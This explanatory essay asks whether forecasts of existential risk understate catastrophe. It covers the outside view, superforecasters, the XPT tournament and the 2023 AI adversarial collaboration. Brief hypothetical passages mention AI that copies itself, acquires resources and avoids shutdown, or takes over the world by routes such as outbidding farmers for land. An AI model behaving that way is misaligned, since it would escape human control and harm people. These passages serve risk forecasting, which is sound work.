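# Do forecasts understate catastrophic risk? The outside view, status quo bias and indefinite thinking

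## Probability forecasts, the outside view and what it means for a forecast to be too low

Forecasts of catastrophic risk estimate how likely it is that some event, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over artificial intelligence, will kill a large part of humanity. Scientists who study these dangers and generalists with strong records in forecasting contests both make such estimates, and betting market prices imply others. Some critics think the estimates are biased toward the world continuing much as it is now. Others think they are about as good as anyone can manage, or that they are too high. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check the forecasts against a large number of outcomes, so the argument draws heavily on what meteorologists and psychologists have learned from forecasts of more ordinary events.

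### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0% and 100% to an event that will either happen or not by some date. The number is meant to stop forecasters from reinterpreting their predictions afterwards. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context, so a person who says it is very hard to prove wrong.

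Grading a number is less obvious than grading a yes or a no. The standard method comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who worried that forecasters were playing the grading system when they should have been reporting what they thought. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that, in its simplest form, is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

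score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome (rain and no rain, say). This doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so the same 10% forecast scores 0.02 or 1.62. Researchers use both versions, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

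The squaring makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is p but announces q. The score she should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when q equals p, so shading her forecast up or down worsens her expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". For rare events the penalty is very small, which matters a good deal for forecasts of catastrophe.

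A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way. It rained on only half of the occasions when the forecast was 80% or more, and on 29% of those when it was between 40% and 59%. Rain was more common when the forecast probability was higher, but the probabilities were too high. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

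### The outside view and the inside view

That 30% is still the right forecast for someone who cannot tell one day from another. Much of the later research on the psychology of forecasting concerns people who overestimate how well they can tell the days apart.

The best-known example comes from the 1970s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a textbook for a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman says that after about a year of Friday meetings, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the book would still take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said, with some embarrassment, that about 40% had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years.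 He also rated the present team slightly below average, though his own written guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway, the book took eight years, and no school ever used it.

The team's two-year guess was an *inside view*, a forecast based on the details of the case itself, such as how many chapters remained and how fast the early ones had gone. Fox's second answer was an *outside view*, which starts from how often similar cases turned out a certain way and leaves the particulars aside at first. The other curriculum teams were the *reference class*, the set of past cases to which the forecaster compares the present one. The *base rate* of failure in that class was 40%, the share of teams that gave up.

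Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky first distinguished the inside and outside views in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, which called them the "internal" and "external" approaches. They argued that the inside view goes wrong in planning because a plan succeeds only if nothing upsets it. A building is finished on time only if the deliveries are on time, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but ten independent mishaps with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of at least one, and people intuitively underestimate this combined risk. Kahneman and Tversky called the resulting optimism the planning fallacy. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) later traced over-optimistic business forecasts to the same source, using the term "inside view".

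Kahneman and Tversky's procedure starts from the base rate and moves toward the intuitive guess, but only as far as the forecaster's past accuracy justifies. In their example, a publisher feels that a manuscript will sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. He thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. That gives an accuracy index of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. A publisher whose hunches had no predictive value would stay at 4,000.

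Most cases belong to several classes at once, which makes the method harder to apply. The manuscript is a book by that author, a book on that topic and a hardcover novel, and each class has its own average. A careless choice of class can assume the conclusion. *Base rates and reference classes* cites an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election, partly by placing him in a class of candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president". By definition, that class contained no past winners.

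Kahneman and Tversky also conceded that their method will very rarely predict an outcome beyond anything yet observed, which limits its use for catastrophes. They defended this by arguing that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many others. That is a good defence when a publisher needs a single best guess, but it doesn't establish how probable the exceptional outcome is. They also noted that directly relevant frequencies are never available for the distant future. The outside view was discouraging for the textbook team, but it tends to be reassuring about human extinction, because the record contains no cases.

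People have since applied both terms to many other habits of thought. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that, because of this, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed replacing them with less ambiguous words. The original meanings, though, are precise enough to keep.

### Superforecasters

For a long time it was unclear whether anyone was good at this. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics and reported in 2005 that they had trouble beating even simple statistical models. But his experts were anonymous and had little reason to try hard. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up a contest among five university-based groups to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date. The Good Judgment Project,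 run by Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won.

After the first year the project put its top 2%, sixty people, into five teams of twelve and called them "superforecasters". If their scores had been due to luck, they should have moved back toward the average in the second year. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that they did not. On the doubled Brier scale, where always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.50, superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 and 0.26, though teamwork explains some of the gap.

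The label sounds grander than it is. Two percent of any group will be in its top two percent, as the blog Slate Star Codex pointed out, and nothing in the data suggests a distinct kind of person. How far ahead the skill extends matters more for catastrophes. The full tournament ran for four years and, according to *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), gathered over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. That is an impressive record, but the average question in the first two years stayed open for 102 days, and nobody has a comparable record on questions about 2100. The project also warned volunteers, in an early training module, against "overpredicting change". That is probably sound advice for a three-month question about a prime minister, but less obviously sound for a question about the rest of the century.

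### When is a forecast too low?

People who complain about forecasts tend to run three claims together.

In the weakest sense, a forecast was too low if the event happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a coup a 10% chance, and the coup happens. She gets a poor Brier score of 0.81, but about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance should happen, and this may be one of them.

Miscalibration over many questions is more informative. Kahneman and Tversky describe a common form. When people state a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, such as the population of a country, the true value should fall outside it about 2% of the time, but it typically does so more than 25% of the time. This is severe overconfidence, but the figure includes misses both above and below the range, so it doesn't by itself show whether people tend to guess too high or too low.

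Forecasts *systematically understate* catastrophe if a whole group's forecasts are too low for that particular kind of event. This can happen even when the group is well calibrated overall. Tetlock and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project's forecasters showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters do, but that finding is about their questions in general. Suppose a group gives a 10% chance to each of 1,000 events, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are large ruptures. If 72 of the ordinary events and 28 of the ruptures happen, then exactly 10% of all the events have happened, and the group looks perfectly calibrated. Yet 28% of the ruptures happened, so the group's forecasts for them were little more than a third of what they should have been. Brier's rain forecasts had the opposite fault, consistently overstating the chance of rain, and he could see it because he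 had 85 forecasts of a single kind of event.

The suspected lean is usually called status quo bias, a slightly unfortunate name because the phrase first described people's choices, not their forecasts. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave students decision problems, such as how to invest an inheritance, and found that an option became more popular when the wording presented it as the existing arrangement. They extrapolated that an incumbent would win 59% to 41% in an election that would otherwise be tied.

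Applied to predictions, status quo bias is a tendency to give too low a probability to large departures from present conditions. Expecting continuity is a bias only if such departures happen more often than the forecasts imply. This bias is distinct from a preference for the status quo, since a minister may cling to an old policy while fully expecting it to end in disaster. Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens*," describes the predictive bias without using the term. He accepts that continuity is a reasonable default for most questions on most days, but objects that experts fall back on it even when they have no relevant precedent, as many did with Covid in early 2020. Kahneman and Tversky had noticed one way this bias could arise. An expert asked about a firm's future revenue tacitly assumes normal conditions and leaves out war, depression and sabotage, so the estimate covers only part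 of the uncertainty.

That last condition is very hard to check for events without precedent. Suppose one forecaster gave an unprecedented war a 1% chance, another gave it 10%, and the war comes. The outcome is evidence for the second forecaster, by ten to one, but it cannot show that 1% was too low. Someone who correctly gives 1% to each of a hundred independent disasters has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of them, and critics will then write about the forecast that looks wrong and not the others. Only a frequency could show that the number was too low. An event that has happened once has no frequency until someone pools it with others in a class such as "great wars" or "technological shocks", and the result then depends mostly on which class is chosen. Kahneman applied the same standard to his own success. He wrote that the outside view's accuracy about the textbook was surely a fluke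 and no evidence for the method.

Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which in 2022 ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest in forecasting threats to humanity. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he says that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, and that the tournament's forecasts could be too high or too low.

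There are four positions on such forecasts. The first is that they are too low, because forecasters rely on a calm past and give too little weight to upheavals that have no precedent in it. The second is that they are about right or too high, because forecasts based on past frequencies are the best available and most predicted disasters never happen. The third is that probabilities this small, for events this unlike anything on record, should not be trusted in either direction. The fourth is the investor Peter Thiel's objection to forecasting itself. He argues that treating the future as a set of chances to hedge, which he calls indefinite thinking, replaces deciding what future to build and planning for it.

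## How far apart the forecasts of catastrophe are

People on every side of this argument cite much the same numbers, most of which come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022. Before then, there were few estimates of the probability of human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord had published his own in *The Precipice*, a few surveys had covered single dangers, and people at one conference had hurriedly written down guesses. In the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that he and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021, when various people were claiming to have foreseen Covid and the two could find no systematic attempt to ask a large group about dangers on this scale.

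### How the tournament worked

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues write in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and think-tank generalists who study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or to its whole future. Only about ten of the experts specialised in nuclear weapons.

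The organisers spent roughly six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for everything from minor harms to human extinction. In the XPT, a *catastrophe* is the death of at least 10% of humans within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million people. *Extinction* means that the human population falls below 5,000, so it can occur even if some people survive. Participants gave probabilities for these outcomes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, both overall and for particular causes. They also answered a selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much money the largest AI training run would cost.

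The forecasting had four stages. Each person first forecast alone. Superforecasters then teamed up with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' conclusions and could revise again. Participants had to explain their forecasts as they went, and they wrote over five million words.

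The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they gave cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. They also paid bonuses for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

### What the two groups forecast

The table shows each group's median, the forecast that half the group exceeded and half fell below, for events by 2100.

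| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost the same | about 1 |

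The experts' figures for separate causes don't add up to the total, partly because they come from different groups. AI specialists gave the figures for AI and nuclear specialists gave those for nuclear war, while the whole expert group gave the figures for "any cause". Another reason is that medians need not add up even when each person's own numbers do.

All of these forecasters thought a catastrophe this century was a real possibility. If the risk were constant from year to year, the experts' 20% would mean one catastrophe about every 350 years on average, and the superforecasters' 9% would mean one about every 830. Karger said the extinction figures seemed very big.

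The superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance of a pandemic catastrophe, including 0.8% from engineered pathogens. They put extinction by an engineered pathogen at only about 0.01%. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that, on these forecasts, nuclear war is about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause human extinction. Ord ranks the two the other way round, giving nuclear war 0.1% and engineered pathogens about 3% over the century to 2120. His nuclear figure is well below the nuclear experts' 0.55%, even though he was estimating existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. So the disagreement is partly about which dangers are serious, and that part would remain even if everyone agreed on the total risk.

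The superforecasters also thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4% versus 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

The size of the gap between the groups depends on whether one measures it in percentage points or as a ratio. Experts and superforecasters were 2.6 percentage points apart on extinction from AI and only 0.5 points apart on extinction from nuclear war, but the ratios between their forecasts were almost identical. Karger advises choosing the measure according to its use. A cost-benefit calculation multiplies the probability by the damage, so an eightfold difference in the probability makes an eightfold difference in the expected damage, however small the probabilities are. Someone trying to get a risk below a tolerable level, such as 5%, will care more about the difference in percentage points.

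The two groups agreed about asteroids and similar hazards, for which there are estimates based on millions of years of data. Karger had thought that the experts might simply be worse at small probabilities and give high numbers for everything. The agreement is evidence against that, though not strong evidence, since both groups could look up the same estimates. It does suggest that the groups disagree when they have no base rate to use.

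Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full XPT report that a reader quoted under the announcement. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts who stayed may therefore have been unusually receptive to arguments about extinction. But Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the dangers to spend 50 hours forecasting them, and three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong. Selection could therefore have raised or lowered either group's median, and the true risk need not lie between the two.

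The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, who gave medians of 2% for extinction from AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. These fall between the superforecasters' answers and the experts', but they offer little corroboration because the same people gave odds of less than one in ten million after seeing a list of familiar rare events.

### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the two sides together, and on AI they did move slightly closer. Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight even on this change, because news during those months may have changed people's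 minds, and because the usual test of statistical significance treats the forecasts as independent when the forecasters had been talking to each other.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They find this hard to explain if people are patiently weighing weak evidence about the distant future, and easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no outcome will come soon enough to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

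The combination of ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who expects AI to improve steadily for years and then become dangerous would also make such forecasts. That expectation doesn't explain as easily why someone would misjudge other people's views.

Another explanation is that the format was poor. Participants who commented on the announcement described anonymous teammates, hastily written notes and replies that took more than a week to arrive. One had wanted to set up calls to work out why people disagreed. In some of the arguments Karger read, an expert would cite Ord's numbers, a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would stop there.

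The groups were much closer on AI progress than on what would follow from it. The experts' median date for the arrival of an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. A superforecaster could thus expect very capable machines within a lifetime and still expect their effects on the world to be gradual.

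People who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for pandemics and nuclear war. A good argument about machine learning shouldn't change anyone's view of nuclear deterrence much, so the correlation suggests that people disagree partly about how fragile the world is in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress on the shorter-run questions that have since resolved, and that the superforecasters underestimated it by more.

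### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Critics of the XPT suspected the two sides had never properly engaged with each other's arguments. Some thought the superforecasters hadn't thought through the arguments about AI, and others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people, more time and AI as the only subject. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, usually with a moderator, to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

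The organisers picked 11 "skeptics" from the XPT participants who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The organisers also sought 11 "concerned" people whom they expected to put it above 10%. They started with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and recruited AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Because the organisers chose both groups to be extreme, the gap between their forecasts does not measure the gap between AI experts in general and superforecasters.

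The question was also different. Participants forecast an *existential catastrophe* caused by AI by 2100, which could happen in either of two ways:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- Civilisation collapses unrecoverably, with either world output below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million, in each case beginning before 2100 and lasting at least a million years.

This definition of existential catastrophe is somewhat broader than the XPT's definition of extinction and much narrower than its definition of catastrophe. For example, a disaster that killed half of humanity would count as a catastrophe in the XPT, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt over a few centuries.

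The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of those six attributed the change to how governments and the public were reacting to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, so much of this modest convergence seems to have come from the news.

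Forecasts also varied widely within each group. At the end, the skeptics' forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2% and the concerned group's from 2.4% to 55%. The highest skeptic forecast was very close to the lowest in the concerned group, while the skeptics' own forecasts differed by as much as a factor of 20,000, compared with a factor of about 170 between the two medians.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the result. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants held one-on-one video calls every two weeks in which each had to summarise the other's position, and Rosenberg and colleagues judged that they did this well. The researchers call this moderate evidence against the theory that the two sides simply misunderstood each other, which seems about right for a study of 22 people.

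Participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. A good crux has to be both informative and reasonably uncertain. Suppose someone at 25% thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and would drop to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it did not. The two possibilities average out to her present forecast, as they should:

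0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Rosenberg and colleagues use this example to illustrate a question that is about 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle who reveals whether AI will cause the catastrophe. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that informative. Questions that would bring the two groups closer together were much harder to find.

One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance, and such a finding would raise their forecast of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if no such finding appeared. For a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned forecaster, learning the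 answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Neither side expected the next few years to do much to settle the matter.

Over longer periods the two groups' forecasts were close. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. For the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population to a misaligned AI, and very low human well-being. They disagreed about the timing. The median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

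That last date is difficult to reconcile with the 90%, since it implies that humans will probably stay in charge for centuries after machines become better at nearly all mental work. Some skeptics argued that physical abilities would matter too and that many less common tasks would still need people. They assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which is the outside view applied to history as a whole. The concerned group started from a different reference class, the large mammals that died out on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Both groups reasoned from past cases, and neither could show that its cases were the right ones.

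Some skeptics who gave low probabilities were still concerned about the risk. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Which numbers can be compared

The AI figures are the ones most often quoted against each other, and they answer several different questions.

| Who forecast, and when | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
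|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022: AI experts / superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 humans left | 2100 | 3% / 0.38% |
| XPT, 2022: AI experts / superforecasters | At least 10% of humans die within five years | 2100 | 12% / 2.13% |
| Collaboration, 2023: concerned / skeptics | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% / 0.12% |
| Collaboration, 2023: concerned / skeptics | More than 60% of humans die within five years | 2100 | 32% / 1% |
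| Collaboration, 2023: concerned / skeptics | Extinction, loss of half the population or very low well-being | Next thousand years | 40% / 30% |
| Ord, in *The Precipice* | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% (one person's estimate) |

The concerned group's 20% can't be compared directly with the XPT experts' 3%, because the group was chosen for its alarm and its figure covers a wider event. The difference therefore doesn't show that experts became far more alarmed within a year. The safest comparisons are between two groups answering the same question, or one group answering two questions. Changing the question from existential catastrophe to the death of 60% of humanity multiplies the skeptics' forecast by about eight and the concerned group's by only 1.6. The skeptics' very low figures are therefore partly due to their belief that killing nearly everyone is much harder than killing most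 people.

None of the questions with a deadline of 2100 counts a future in which AI permanently takes control but the human population and the economy remain large. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration objected to this. He broadly agreed with the concerned group but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone with that view can't infer much about how well things will go from a low forecast of extinction.

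The 2025 paper by Karger and colleagues reports forecasts completed by the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The collaboration was over by the end of May 2023. The medians therefore reflect what these people believed before most of the recent progress in AI, and we can't tell from them alone whether forecasters today are too calm or too alarmed.

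## The case that the forecasts are too low

People who think the forecasts are too low are mostly objecting to the superforecasters' estimates, especially their 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. They rarely dispute the superforecasters' skill on ordinary questions, but they argue that the habits behind that skill, such as starting from past frequencies and distrusting dramatic stories, make the estimates too low when the question is about something new.

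### Events with no precedent

Much of the evidence for the outside view comes from tasks that people do again and again. In one experiment, people who described in detail when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas. Those who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished.

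The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts these experiments in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) and accepts their results. He compares predicting a student's next essay from her earlier ones to drawing another ball from a barrel after many similar balls have come out. The method works because the old cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and because much the same causes operate each time. An AI that could repeatedly redesign itself to become more intelligent would differ from farming or the steam engine far more than one essay differs from the next, so the shopping experiments give no reason to trust forecasts about it that are based on past frequencies. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) applies the same reasoning to present-day AI. If a model can draft an academic paper in an afternoon, what one person could achieve without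 it is a poor guide to what one person can achieve now.

Yudkowsky had set out the position two years earlier in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue between "Plato", who wants to use the outside view for everything, and a doubter called Phaecrinon. Phaecrinon points out that the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon had no earlier landings to count. They succeeded by calculating in advance how the parts would behave. So detailed calculation works better where people understand the parts very well, and past frequencies work better where people have done a task many times but can't calculate the details, as when writing a textbook. A new and poorly understood process fits neither description. Phaecrinon thinks people can sometimes say something useful about such a process by reasoning from its causes, but only with great uncertainty.

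Yudkowsky gives Plato some good arguments. One is that we trust engineers because their calculations have a record of success, so anyone without such a record shouldn't overrule the frequencies. Another is that a poor estimate may still be the best one available. Someone who has only watched humans sleep should probably guess that a cat will sleep for about eight hours. Cats sleep much longer, but the guess is reasonable for someone with no other evidence.

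*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology and its risks at each stage of his career. That record is a reason to distrust the conclusions he draws by reasoning from causes, but the inference he criticizes, from Christmas shopping to self-improving machines, is still just as weak.

In a reply to the 2010 essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the two views lie on a continuum. He thought the important question was how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out a lot of detail, and he asked how well other people had predicted things with them. His demand for a track record is fair, but it applies to both sides, because nobody has a record of predicting this kind of event from past frequencies either.

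Zucker uses Covid to argue against assuming continuity. On 31 January 2020 the news site Vox asked on Twitter whether the new virus would become a deadly pandemic, and answered "No". A week later one of its reporters, Kelsey Piper, wrote that there was far too much uncertainty to reassure anyone. Even she spoke of a death toll that might reach the tens of thousands, but millions died.

Covid is an awkward example, however, because influenza pandemics had killed a million people or more in 1918, 1957 and 1968, and a forecaster who counted them would have been more worried than Vox was. The commentators' mistake was to take no outside view, or one that included only recent false alarms. Zucker recommends more forecasting, through prediction markets and similar platforms. He cites Metaculus, a site where volunteers post probabilities. Its users gave roughly a 12% chance that by 2050 the world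 would be on a path where AI causes human extinction. His complaint is about pundits and officials, and the forecasts he recommends are much higher than the superforecasters'.

### Choosing the past cases

The difficulty of choosing a reference class is much older than arguments about AI. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1949 of competing classes "from which different probabilities will result". Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, still describe the problem as an obstruction to estimating a single probability. A life insurer can tolerate the ambiguity because it cares about averages over thousands of customers and can check them, but a forecaster of human extinction has only one case and no way to check the forecast.

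Yudkowsky calls the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". In the 2010 essay, he shows how three people can each place self-improving AI in a different set of past cases and reach incompatible conclusions.

| Reference class | Past cases | What it suggests about self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming (a LessWrong user called taw) | Prophecies of paradise or doom, with an alleged success rate of 0% | Nothing much will happen |
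| New modes of growth (Hanson) | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The next mode will double in size every week or two |
| Changes in how the world produces complex designs (Yudkowsky) | The origin of life, the start of human invention | Anyone who expects continuity will look foolish |

Hanson extrapolated from the doubling times of four past cases of growth to the next one. Animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, the population of human hunters about every 230,000 years, that of farmers every 860 years, and the recent industrial economy every 15 years. His method is clearly an outside view, yet it implies growth far faster than the XPT's superforecasters thought at all likely.

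So an outside view can also give a high estimate of risk. To claim that the forecasts are too low, critics have to show that forecasters tend to pick reference classes that give low estimates. The class of failed prophecies does look rigged in this way. Its success rate is 0% only if one leaves out farming and industry, which both brought new worlds, either because nobody prophesied them or because they don't seem mystical enough. Any class drawn from human history will also give a low estimate of extinction risk, because nobody would be around to compile a history that contained an extinction.

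Kokotajlo thinks much of the trouble comes from how people use the term "outside view". He had heard people apply it to trend lines, deference to experts, hunches about how rare something must be, and the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. His rough impression was that only about a fifth of the uses he came across involved a reference class. A feeling that something is too weird to happen favours continuity, and calling it an outside view gives it a credibility that the experiments don't support. Others who discussed his proposal hadn't run into this problem, though neither they nor Kokotajlo had counted uses of the term. One of them thought most intellectuals still pay too little attention to past frequencies.

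Yudkowsky's earliest statement of the objection is more even-handed than critics' current use of it. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing-list exchange, he reserved the term "outside view" for cases where one can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. When people make up the reference class after asking the question, he argued, the answer they want affects which cases seem relevant. They may remember successful predictions of novel events or failed ones, depending on what they hope to prove. This bias can make forecasts too high as well as too low. The concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration chose large mammals that died out after humans arrived, a class that suggests a high risk.

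Plato again argues for the defenders that if people may argue about reference classes, every manager with a late software project will say that it belongs with the projects that finished on time. A crude rule that nobody may adjust protects against this, and forecasters who follow one will probably do better on average than those who treat each case as special. But the rule has to specify which class to use, and it more or less does so for software projects but not for AI.

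### Routes to disaster that nobody listed

Forecasters who don't use a reference class may instead think through the ways AI could kill everyone. In *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts*, J Bostock (2025) says he thinks superforecasters went wrong when they did this. By his account, they considered pandemics, nuclear war and chemical weapons, decided that none was likely to kill everybody, and concluded that extinction was very unlikely. Their list left out possibilities such as an AI that runs the world's industry and overheats the atmosphere as a by-product. Bostock calls the error "exhaustive free association", which means writing down whatever comes to mind and then reasoning as if nothing else were possible.

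He concedes that the method usually works. Someone planning a party can list nearly everything she needs because she has been to a lot of parties. A mathematician can do better and prove that a problem reduces to a fixed number of cases. A forecaster thinking about machines cleverer than herself has neither experience nor proof. Another commenter on *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts* suggested that lists fail when there is an adversary, which seems right, because an adversary will look for whatever the list left out, as a burglar looks for the one window that a householder forgot to close.

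A list's headings can also mislead. One reader of Bostock's post noticed that pandemics, nuclear war and chemical weapons have all already killed many people. He proposed starting from what humans need to live, such as breathable air, a tolerable temperature and land for growing food, and asking whether an AI could take each of these away. It could, for example, earn money and outbid farmers for land for data centres. He admitted that it was harder to judge whether AI could ever buy all the farmland than whether it could start a nuclear war.

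Bostock may be wrong about what the superforecasters did, however. A participant in the XPT replied that most of those he met had not listed methods of killing. They had tried to imagine how AI could differ enough from ordinary technology to attempt something like starting a nuclear war, mostly failed, and saw no point in analysing the methods. He preferred to call this "proof by failure of imagination". If he is right, the superforecasters stopped before they considered methods. That doesn't make their conclusion more reliable, since they still inferred that something was improbable because they couldn't picture it.

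How much an incomplete list matters depends on the fraction *f* of the total risk that it covers. The true figure is roughly the listed risk divided by *f*. To get from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%, *f* would have to be about one-eighth, and nothing in Bostock's argument shows that it is one-eighth rather than nine-tenths. The list of safeguards is likely to be incomplete too, because people will respond to a developing threat in ways that nobody wrote down in 2022. Bostock also warns that "exhaustive free association" is an easy accusation to make against almost any argument. Being able to imagine a catastrophe is no better as evidence than being unable to. In the comments, Bostock describes how such disputes get stuck when one person easily imagines an AI taking over the world through an internet connection and the other cannot imagine it at all.

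### Answers that sound absurd

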